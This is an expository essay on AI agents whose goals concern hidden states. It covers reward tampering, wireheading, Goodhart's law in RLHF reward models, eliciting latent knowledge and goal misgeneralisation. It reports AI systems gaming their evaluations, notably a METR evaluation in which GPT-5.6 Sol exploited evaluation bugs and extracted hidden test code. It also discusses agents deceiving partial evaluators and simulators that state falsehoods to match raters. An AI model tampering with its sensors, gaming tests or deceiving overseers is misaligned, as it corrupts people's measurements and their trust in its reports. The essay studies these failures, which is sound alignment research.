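A related proposal changes which function evaluates the agent's plans. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski contrasts standard reinforcement learners, which predict the reward they will receive, with *observation-utility agents*. These evaluate predicted outcomes with their current utility function, rather than predicting what score that function, or whatever has replaced it, would produce after the plan.

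To see what this fixes and what it doesn't, suppose the heating controller can also rewrite its scoring program so that the program always awards 1 point. Doing so carries a penalty of 0.05, which the controller deducts separately. The table shows how three designs would score the options. The first two start with a program that awards a point when the reading is 20, and the third starts with one that awards a point when the room is at 20.

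| What the controller maximises | Heat the room | Warm the sensor | Rewrite the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score it will receive | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Its present program's score for the predicted reading | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Its present program's score for the predicted room temperature | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

A controller that judges plans by its present program has no reason to rewrite that program, but it still warms its sensor if the program scores sensor readings. Demski describes the same failure in a system that learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images and then tries to make it happen. An observation-utility agent would not tamper with the recogniser, but it might play a video of bridge-building to its own camera. To prevent that, the utility function has to take the state of a model as its input, as Hibbard's does.

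*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) concludes, more strongly, that an agent's option to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the reward as evidence about a utility function, as de Font-Reaulx later did for human reward. To stop the agent from seizing its reward sensor, they also constrain which actions it may take.

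### The apricot on the plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a simple example of a goal about the world. Someone wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives images from a camera, and it gets a reward when a human observer sees an apricot and presses a button. It could earn the reward with a cheap fake apricot, or by taking control of the button or its signal.

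Suppose the agent can either try to place a real apricot on the plate or show the camera a picture of one. Trying to place the apricot succeeds with probability 0.9 and deducts 0.2 points. Showing the picture always produces the wanted percept and deducts 0.05 points. A real apricot on the plate also produces that percept, while a failed attempt leaves the plate visibly empty. An agent that gets 1 point for the percept expects $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.70$ points from trying to place the apricot and $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ from showing the picture, so it shows the picture. An agent that gets 1 point for an apricot on the plate also expects 0.70 points from trying to place it, but expects $0 - 0.05 = -0.05$ from showing the picture, so it tries to place the apricot.

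The two agents can have the same information and the same model. Both predict that the picture would fill the camera's view with an apricot. They differ only in which predicted variables they score.

It is tempting to object that the second agent is really after a *belief* that there is an apricot on the plate, since it has no access to the plate except through its beliefs. An agent that scored its own later confidence would indeed make the same choice here. It would remember using the picture, so it would not come to believe in the apricot. In general, if an agent remembers what it did and updates its beliefs correctly, its later confidence will on average equal its present confidence that the plan will work:

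$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{apricot} \mid o, a) \mid a\right] = P(\text{apricot} \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the plan and $o$ is what the agent observes afterwards. Aiming for the belief therefore differs from aiming for the apricot only if a plan interferes with the agent's memory or reasoning. Suppose the agent can, for a penalty of 0.10, show itself the picture and erase its memory of having done so. It would then be certain that there was an apricot on the plate.

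| Goal | Place an apricot | Show a picture | Show a picture and forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percept of an apricot | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Belief in an apricot | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Apricot on the plate | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Each goal leads to a different choice. The agent that wants an apricot on the plate foresees that the last plan would make it feel sure of success, but it judges the plan by its current beliefs, according to which the plate would be empty. It uses its beliefs to choose a plan but does not aim to produce any particular belief.

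Bentham's test gives the same result. If someone unplugged the camera right after the agent acted, placing the apricot would still score 0.70 for the agent that wants an apricot on the plate, even though that agent would never learn whether it had succeeded. The same action would score −0.20 for the agent that wants the percept.

The agent that wants an apricot on the plate still has a reason to keep its camera accurate, as the room controller did with its sensor, because an accurate camera lets it check the plate and try again if the first attempt failed. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* observes, even an ordinary reward-maximiser has some reason not to corrupt observations it needs to choose its actions. That reason disappears if the reward depends on a separate camera that the agent uses for nothing else.

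A reward defined over an agent's internal state can stop matching the designer's intent when training changes how the agent stores its beliefs. A network might store 90 per cent confidence that an apricot is on the plate as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1), and after further training store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would then encourage the agent to keep apricots off the plate. The paper's remedy is to have the agent judge future plans with both its present predictive model and its present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by altering its future model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

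### Whether the model contains the variable

The apricot agent could have its goal because its model had a variable for the apricot and its utility function referred to that variable. A system that learns its own model may have no such variable.

There is some reason to expect capable agents to model more than their observations. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), an agent that cannot observe the true state needs beliefs about it, and a way to update them, to behave competently. An earlier proof that general agents must contain a model of their environment covered only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, though the randomness makes the model recovered from them less accurate.

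But a model can be accurate without dividing the world into the same variables as its designers do. Levine asks whose hidden variables would appear in a model recovered from an agent's behaviour, and whether the variables of two models must translate into each other if the models make identical predictions. If they don't have to, an agent could have an excellent model of the kitchen in which nothing corresponded to an apricot.

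The model may also leave out a difference that matters to the goal. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) warns that a model can predict plausible observations and still fail to separate states that respond differently to an intervention. A wax apricot and a real one may look identical to a camera, although only the real one squashes when someone steps on it. An agent that learned from short videos in which nobody touched the fruit could predict every frame using a single variable for both, and would then have no way to prefer the real one. More data of the same kind would not help, because training a model to predict observations leads it to include a difference only if some possible observation reveals it.

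### Picking the variable out

Even when the model contains the right variable, the utility function still has to refer to it. Hibbard notes that referring to the variable is easy in chess, where designers can write the whole model in advance, and impossible if they know nothing about the environment. The physical world falls between these cases. Designers can give the agent descriptions, images or other specifications of what they care about, and the agent can look for matching structures in the model it learns. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching.

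This becomes harder as models become too complex for the people who have to check them. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a self-driving car's model of the streets is within its passengers' understanding of the world. He contrasts the car with an imagined server that learns how billions of people influence one another, and whose model no human brain could understand. An engineer could hardly search that model for the variable that represents "happy customer".

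The agent could instead learn from labelled examples which states of its model count as success. Demski calls this *model-utility learning*. If people show the agent bridges under construction and label them as such, it might reasonably reject a video of bridge-building, because in its model nobody would be building a bridge.

However, the examples fit at least as well with the hypothesis that "build a bridge" means "bring about one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building". This hypothesis even fits any examples that people labelled by mistake. Designers can show the agent a fake bridge and label it as a failure, but that doesn't count against the hypothesis, under which the label itself makes the fake a failure. To refute it, someone would have to give the same example two opposite labels.

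Demski suggests asking people to judge the hypotheses themselves, for example by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The agent's hypothesis would then disagree with their answers. But the agent would have to explain its model well enough for people to understand the question, which brings back the problem of models that people cannot follow.

Yudkowsky sets out the general difficulty as a toy problem. The hidden variables $E_{1,t}, \ldots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$, and $E_{1,t}$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent takes an action $A_t$ and receives a complicated percept $S_t$, such as a camera image, and a simple reward $R_t$. At first, its designers restrict its actions to a range $\theta$. Within that range only the variables $E_1$ to $E_m$ can change, and the rest stay at 0. As long as they do, the reward matches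 the goal:

$$E_{m+1,t} = \cdots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}$$

Later, the agent gains more actions and can change the other variables too. Some of these changes produce reward without an apricot and are easier than placing one.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Let $E_2$ be 1 when there is a picture in front of the camera, and let the reward be 1 when either $E_1$ or $E_2$ is 1. As long as $E_2$ stays at 0, the reward, $E_1$ (the apricot) and "$E_1$ or $E_2$" (an apricot or a picture) have the same value at every step. An agent could have learned to pursue any of them, just as either heating controller could be running in a house where the sensor is out of reach.

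Yudkowsky wants a method that produces an agent that keeps pursuing $E_1$ and uses its new abilities to do so more effectively. This rules out making the agent safe by switching off its learning. He also requires that the agent eventually be able to interfere with every part of its percept. Otherwise, an agent that seemed to succeed might have learned to pursue only some part of $S$ that always matched the apricot, and that match would fail if the agent could put a screen in front of its camera.

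He considers two approaches to the problem. The first is to use the statistics of causal models to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's percepts while the agent is passive, and then make that cause the goal. The second is to train the agent not to tamper. Designers would repeatedly widen its range of action, at first sending an extra signal $Q$ whenever it obtained a reward by a fake route. They would then switch $Q$ off and see whether the agent avoided new fake routes without it.

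Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is easier to try, but suspects that the agent might learn only to avoid interfering with its own signals. He is more hopeful that an agent pointed at the cause would keep putting apricots on plates if somebody else interfered with the reward button. The heating controller with a path-specific objective supports his suspicion, because it leaves the room cold if a lamp has warmed its sensor.

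### When the model changes

A learning system may replace the model that its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the result an *ontological crisis*. The agent's original goal may not be well defined in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves the problem.

Suppose a controller's first model gives the room a single temperature, and its goal is for that temperature to be 20 degrees. After someone installs more sensors, the controller learns a better model, in which the air is 17 degrees near the floor and 23 near the ceiling. The goal might now be an average of 20, which the room already has, or 20 at the sofa, or at least 20 everywhere. The old model did not distinguish between these goals, so it does not determine which one the controller should pursue.

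Demski suggests that the system could use model-utility learning to relearn its goal from the original examples each time its model changed. That would work if the examples included rooms with warm ceilings and cold floors. If they all came from rooms with well-mixed air, every candidate would fit them equally well.

A model can also be wrong without ever changing. The room controller's model, for example, wrongly predicted that warming the sensor would warm the room. Hibbard's formula offers little protection against such errors because it uses only the single most probable model. However, he suggests that agents should keep improving their models after they start pursuing their goals. A controller with a goal about the room benefits from discovering such an error, because it can then make better plans for warming the room.

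### Values that refer to people's own models

These difficulties become more serious when the goal is to give people what they want. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about hidden variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. They also care about how these things really are, not just their own estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

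An AI that learned from people's judgments could easily mistake their estimate of a hidden variable for the variable itself. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide in an obscure country but the pictures do not show it, the person will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures from other worlds show mass graves on the news, the person will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people mind genocide only when it reaches the news.

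Asking people to rank the AI's actions would not solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences. Someone from before modern science, for example, could not fit genetic engineering into their model of the world. Watching what people do is also limited, because their choices reveal little about how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect.

A better-informed AI will therefore repeat a person's mistakes if it plans with the person's model of the world, but its own model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not settle for believing that they are, but an accurate model contains no ghosts. He defines the *pointers problem* as finding what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds"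 means. He is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

In a reply, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski uses the more ordinary example of depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of those problems might have no variable for depression, and so no obvious way to help people who want to be rid of it. The AI should not respond by trying to convince them they are cured.

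Translating each of the person's variables into the AI's model might work in some cases, but Demski doubts that a good translation always exists. He proposes instead that the AI tracks depression well if, according to the person's own model, its estimates correlate with how depressed people really are. If the standard were correlation with the person's estimates, the AI could improve its score by deceiving them. A person can believe that someone else tracks a condition better than they do, as many patients believe of an excellent psychiatrist.

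This explains how people can have reason to trust a model they do not share. Its weakness is that people can be wrong about which experts to trust, and Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. He argues that if the hidden variable does not objectively exist, only the people who care about it can decide what counts as a more accurate model of it.

He also thinks the ghosts are a problem only in some cases. If people already have settled views about what would matter in a world without ghosts, the AI can act on those. But suppose a community bases its rules about honesty and murder on keeping its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, or drop both, and they might not trust their own first reaction. They would then have no existing preference for the AI to find until they had thought further.

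A correct pointer may also lead to a variable the system can change. A controller whose goal is to keep the room as the tenant wants it could talk the tenant into wanting 10 degrees to save on heating. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, in which the AI tampers with people's values instead of its own reward. In a later book, Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the controller evaluated tomorrow's room by what the tenant wants today, it would gain nothing from persuasion. But if the tenant wanted 20 degrees today, then fell ill overnight and wanted 22 in the morning, the controller would still aim for 20.

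## Training on a proxy for a hidden state

Developers who cannot write down a goal about a hidden state usually train a system on something they can observe and hope the difference won't matter much. Some of what they lose is purely statistical, and they would lose it even if the system could not affect the measurement. That loss is often milder than people expect, and it differs in kind from what happens when a controller warms its own sensor.

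### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a housing company tests many heating controllers and wants to keep the ones that make tenants most comfortable. Each controller has a hidden quality $q$. The company sees only a score $m = q + e$, where the measurement error $e$ is independent of $q$. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. How good is a controller with a score of 4?

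A quality of 4 with no error would produce that score, and so would a quality of 2 with an error of 2. The second combination is about 55 times as likely, because two moderate deviations together are more probable than one very large one. The expected quality is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which reduces to this when both means are 0:

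$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

So the company gets half the quality that the score indicated. This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it *regressional Goodhart*, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and remarks that Bayes' rule seems enough to correct for it. Here, the company would halve every score, which wouldn't change the ranking, but the ranking was already fine. The company overestimated its choice but still chose well, because only about one controller in 44 has a quality of 2 or more.

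The result depends on how rare large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, so that enormous errors do occasionally turn up. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve near the middle but has much fatter tails. If the controllers' errors followed it, high scores would mean something quite different:

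| Score | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

In the last column, the expected quality never gets much above 1, and it falls as the score rises beyond about 4. A score of 20 almost certainly comes from a freak error, such as a sensor mounted above a stove, and freak errors happen to good and bad controllers alike. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality does, the average quality of the candidates above a threshold returns to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, this average rises without limit.

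Neither result lets selection make things worse than picking at random. For that, the error has to depend on the quality. Suppose the makers of bad controllers put more work into impressing the testers, so that quality and error have a covariance of −1.5, and let the error's variance be 4. Everything is still normal. But the expected quality of a controller with a score of 4 is now

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 1.5}{1 + 4 - 3} = -1$$

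which is worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the measure too hard is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. A follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructs a strong case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster there when the error's tail is lighter. The advice to worry mainly about heavy tails comes from models with independent errors, and it doesn't carry over.

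### Rewards learned from people's judgments

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for how good the answer is.

Gao and his co-authors wanted to measure how optimising against a proxy affects real quality, which would normally require a great many human judgments. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and held back another 10,000 for validation. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold score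 rose at first and later fell.

In one of their methods, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the best. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000 and it still predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores.

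If the errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score could not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the error depends on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose quality lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average 0 at every level of quality. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from candidates in that middle range, because only their scores contain any error, and the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high it is set.

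Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original, where the reward model is more reliable. Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this too. Suppose a model's answers exceed a score of $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, and that the high scores are due entirely to error. Answers above 1,000 are then one in a million. A new policy that gives such answers one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 10 or more for a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers above a million one time in 100,000, the average rises at least as much for a divergence of about 0.00015, so the penalty is almost zero even though the answers are no better.

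Kwa and colleagues found no effect this large in the reward models they tested. For one model, they looked for the highest-scoring input they could find. Using that input 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.026. However, the models were small, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### When the system makes the error

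So far, the company has only picked among candidates whose errors already existed. A controller that can warm its own sensor, however, produces the error itself.

Suppose that in every test house, the sensor is accurate and the reading controller cannot reach it. The reading always matches the room's temperature, so the formula above predicts no loss. The company then moves the controller to a house where it can reach the sensor, and the reading goes to 20 while the room stays at 10. Studying past errors would not have revealed this, because the error did not exist until the controller could reach the sensor. Halving the reading would not help either. *Embedded Agency*, following the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only the *regressional* one resembles the noisy scores above. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside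 the range where the proxy and the goal correlate. *Causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart cover policies that manipulate the proxy.

An agent can manipulate an evaluator who sees only part of what happens, even without access to a sensor. Suppose a tenant rates the heating every morning at breakfast. A controller that heats only the kitchen, and only from seven to nine, will get excellent ratings even if the flat is otherwise freezing. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes the general case, in which the agent observes the full state, the evaluator observes some function $O(\tau)$ of the whole history $\tau$, and the agent can raise the return that the evaluator sees without raising the true one. The result comes from 2024 work by Lang and others.

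*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces part of the trouble to a mismatch in the training data. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may read the entire history while the rater saw only some of it. If the tenant gave good ratings without knowing the bedroom was cold, the reward model would learn that a cold bedroom is acceptable. Lang and others found that this mismatch leads to *deceptive inflation*, where the system makes things look better than they are, and to *overjustification*, where it puts too much effort into making its good work visible, for instance by overheating the kitchen so that the tenant notices. One remedy is to show the reward model only what the rater saw, which at least removes the mismatch.

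*RLHS* (2025) points out that evaluators who see everything may still give wrong feedback because they predict the consequences badly. A tenant could inspect every room, rate the heating highly, and be shocked by the bill a month later. The paper proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback.

### Asking the system what it knows

A system that has fooled its evaluator may still have accurate information about what it did. If people could get that information from the system, they would not need to see everything themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting this information and illustrated it with a vault.

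An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. It searches over action sequences, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, so it seems natural to add a part, the *reporter*, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

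People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* translates the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and reports whether any are inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Both give the same answers in these training cases. After a theft that no person could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

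Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this in theorems about causal influence diagrams. Their first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward it for giving the right temperature. The reports don't include sunshine, which nobody measures. The AI may be able to infer it, since sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers cannot directly reward a correct answer about it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

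A variable can be hidden from people even when they receive all the data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-ranging measurements to a human operator. The operator sees every point but can't tell what object the points belong to, while the drone's software can.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given its model of the world and what it has observed:

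$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat y$$

Here $y$ stands for the answer, $\mathcal{M}^A$ for the agent's model and $o$ for the agent's observations. By this definition, a weather AI that is 51 per cent sure of sunshine is honest if it says without qualification that the sun is shining.

An honest statement can be false because the speaker's information is imperfect or because his model of the world is wrong. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes honestly make a false call, and no referee with the same information could do better. Another referee mistakenly believes that his perfectly reliable linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores them and gets the call wrong. He is also honest, but he had the information to get it right.

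Friedl and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer, a policy is honest if and only if it is truthful. This is encouraging because developers cannot inspect an agent's beliefs to reward honesty, but they can sometimes check the facts. Even the first referee would maximise his expected reward by being honest if an infallible video check rewarded every correct call, but developers still lack infallible checks.

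### Mistakes that a system can learn

In their code-correctness example, an AI reads pieces of code and says whether each is correct. The evaluator, a human engineer, judges the same code, and the AI gets 1 point when its answer matches the engineer's. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator believes.

The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, on some question that arises in training, the agent's best guess at the evaluator's judgment differs from the best guess at the truth:

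$$\operatorname*{argmax}_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \operatorname*{argmax}_y P(Y = y \mid o)$$

$E$ is the evaluator's judgment and $Y$ is the truth. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses an optimal policy under every change of conditions considered, which here means the conditions in training.

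Suppose some of the code contains a subtle bug that the AI can recognise but the engineer might miss. The AI's score on that code then depends on how often the engineer misses it.

| Engineer misses the bug | Score for an honest AI | Score for an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the first two rows, the most likely judgment is that the code is incorrect, which is true, so honesty is optimal. In the last two rows, the most likely judgment is that the code is correct. An agent that gives any other answer there loses points and is not robustly capable. A capable agent also has an accurate model of the code, so it says the code is correct while believing it is incorrect.

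By this reasoning, random labelling errors do no harm as long as they are a minority in every kind of code. If an engineer mislabels a tenth of all the code at random, the honest AI loses a tenth of its points, but no other policy can score higher. An engineer who mislabels only 1 per cent of the code could do more damage if the mislabelled code all contained the same kind of bug. The overall error rate of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to whether training on them favours honesty.

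The theorem's conclusion applies only to the conditions in training. An AI could copy the engineer's blindness to one kind of bug and be honest about everything else without losing a point, so the theorem doesn't establish that the AI will copy mistakes the engineer hasn't made yet. The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects only its own score. That assumption fits a system that answers questions, but not a controller whose actions heat the room.

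### Perfect feedback

Developers can respond by using only questions that the evaluator gets right, as Christiano and colleagues proposed. According to the second theorem, this is still not enough. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

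The proof compares a utility function that gives a point for the best estimate of the truth with one that gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator.

1. In training, the evaluator's judgment and the best estimate of the truth always coincide, so the two functions recommend the same answers. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*: under every training condition, both functions have exactly the same optimal policies.
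2. Consider an agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator under all conditions. In training, its answers are optimal by both standards, so it counts as robustly capable there.
3. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent of that kind, including this one.
4. Outside training, on code with a bug that the engineer would miss, the agent calls the code correct.

The steps rest on a lemma about *goal misgeneralisation*, which does not involve questions and answers. An agent misgeneralises when it is optimal by the training objective under the training conditions, but elsewhere competently pursues another goal and does very badly by the original one. An agent that merely becomes incompetent in a new environment does not qualify. The lemma states that if the training environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, a strategy that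 may output any capable agent may output one that misgeneralises.

The two heating controllers are an example of this, because they act alike until they can reach the sensor. Someone who picks the best performer before then could get either one.

The points came from the evaluator's judgments throughout, so the simulator, rather than the honest agent, generalises the actual scoring rule faithfully. The simulator misgeneralises only by comparison with what the developers meant by that rule, as with Armstrong's button-pressing AI.

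### What the impossibility amounts to

The second theorem establishes that training may produce the simulator, but not how likely this is. The proof is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 runs and with one that never does. Christiano and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

The proof also relies heavily on the premise of indifference, which is that a procedure may output any agent that performs perfectly. Given this premise, the proof only needs to show that the simulator performs perfectly and goes on to answer falsely. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But real training algorithms are not indifferent. They find some networks much more readily than others, even when the feedback depends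 only on behaviour, and the theorem would not apply to an algorithm with a strong enough bias towards honest ones.

It is an open question whether they have that preference. In the SmartVault, translation might well be easier to learn, because a translator can reuse the work the AI has already done to predict the video, while a simulator needs a working model of how people draw conclusions. But if the AI divides up the world differently from people, as in the earlier discussion of goals about hidden states, translation could be very complicated and human reasoning relatively simple to copy. Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so their result describes a case that is easier than the real one in at least this respect.

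Another way to avoid this problem is to use the agent's internals. If a probe could show that the AI had represented a bug while calling the code correct, training could penalise the discrepancy, and the simulator and the honest agent would no longer get the same score. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. But the probe would then itself be a measurement, and a system under training pressure might change how it represents bugs. Earlier results with probes on a grid-world agent give little reason to think that probes would catch this change.

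Developers could also add better data, using more sensors, staged thefts and code with planted bugs. This would let them reward the truth in cases that would otherwise fool them. Each such case rules out some simulators, but a simulator of the better-equipped evaluator would survive, and the theorem applies to it as long as that evaluator would be wrong under at least one condition. In practice, it may matter a good deal whether the system is ever likely to meet such a condition.

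Economists have ways of getting people to answer honestly. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why such methods don't solve the problem of making an AI honest. The auctioneer has to hand over the object each time, whereas an AI in use gets no reward for its answers, so its honesty has to come from the goals that training gave it.

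### What trained systems have done

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation create the ambiguity on purpose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in small game worlds with two kinds of level. In one world, a mouse must find cheese. On *non-distinguishing* levels, the cheese is in the corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner does as well as one that looks for cheese. On *distinguishing* levels, the cheese is somewhere else. In another world, the agent is supposed to use keys to open chests. When there are few keys and many chests, collecting every key is a good policy whether the agent wants keys for their own sake or to open chests.

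The agents did well on the non-distinguishing levels in every set-up except a version of the keys world in which they had never trained on such levels. On the distinguishing levels, performance depended on the training method and the mix of levels. Agents that did badly at the intended goal tended to do well at the proxy, although the researchers had never rewarded the proxy itself. These agents had kept their skills and were using them to reach the corner or hoard keys.

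The remedy in the paper's title concentrates training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This strategy is not indifferent, because it selects levels on which the two goals disagree. It needs a correct reward on those levels, which is easy to supply in a game where the program stores the cheese's location. When the state is hidden, the developers cannot score the levels that would distinguish the goals.

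With large language models, the separation can appear without anyone arranging it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a suite of software tasks. Its main measure is the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The hidden quantity is the model's ability to do the work, and the proxy is passing the task's automatic checks.

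METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. In some intermediate submissions, it packaged exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

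| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first figure follows its standard method of counting cheating runs as failures, which may underestimate the model because it might have been able to solve those tasks properly. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest figure amounts to nearly seven working weeks. That is far beyond what the suite can measure, as only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests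 more than any model before it*. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The same runs produced a figure more than 20 times as high when passing the checks was all that counted. This is a large gap between the score and what it is supposed to measure, but it doesn't show that the model targets the score for its own sake. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and prompts also affects how often models cheat, and it tested capability more than aims. To find out what the model was aiming for, researchers would need to change what the cheating achieves and see whether the model still cheats, as in the kind of experiment described earlier.

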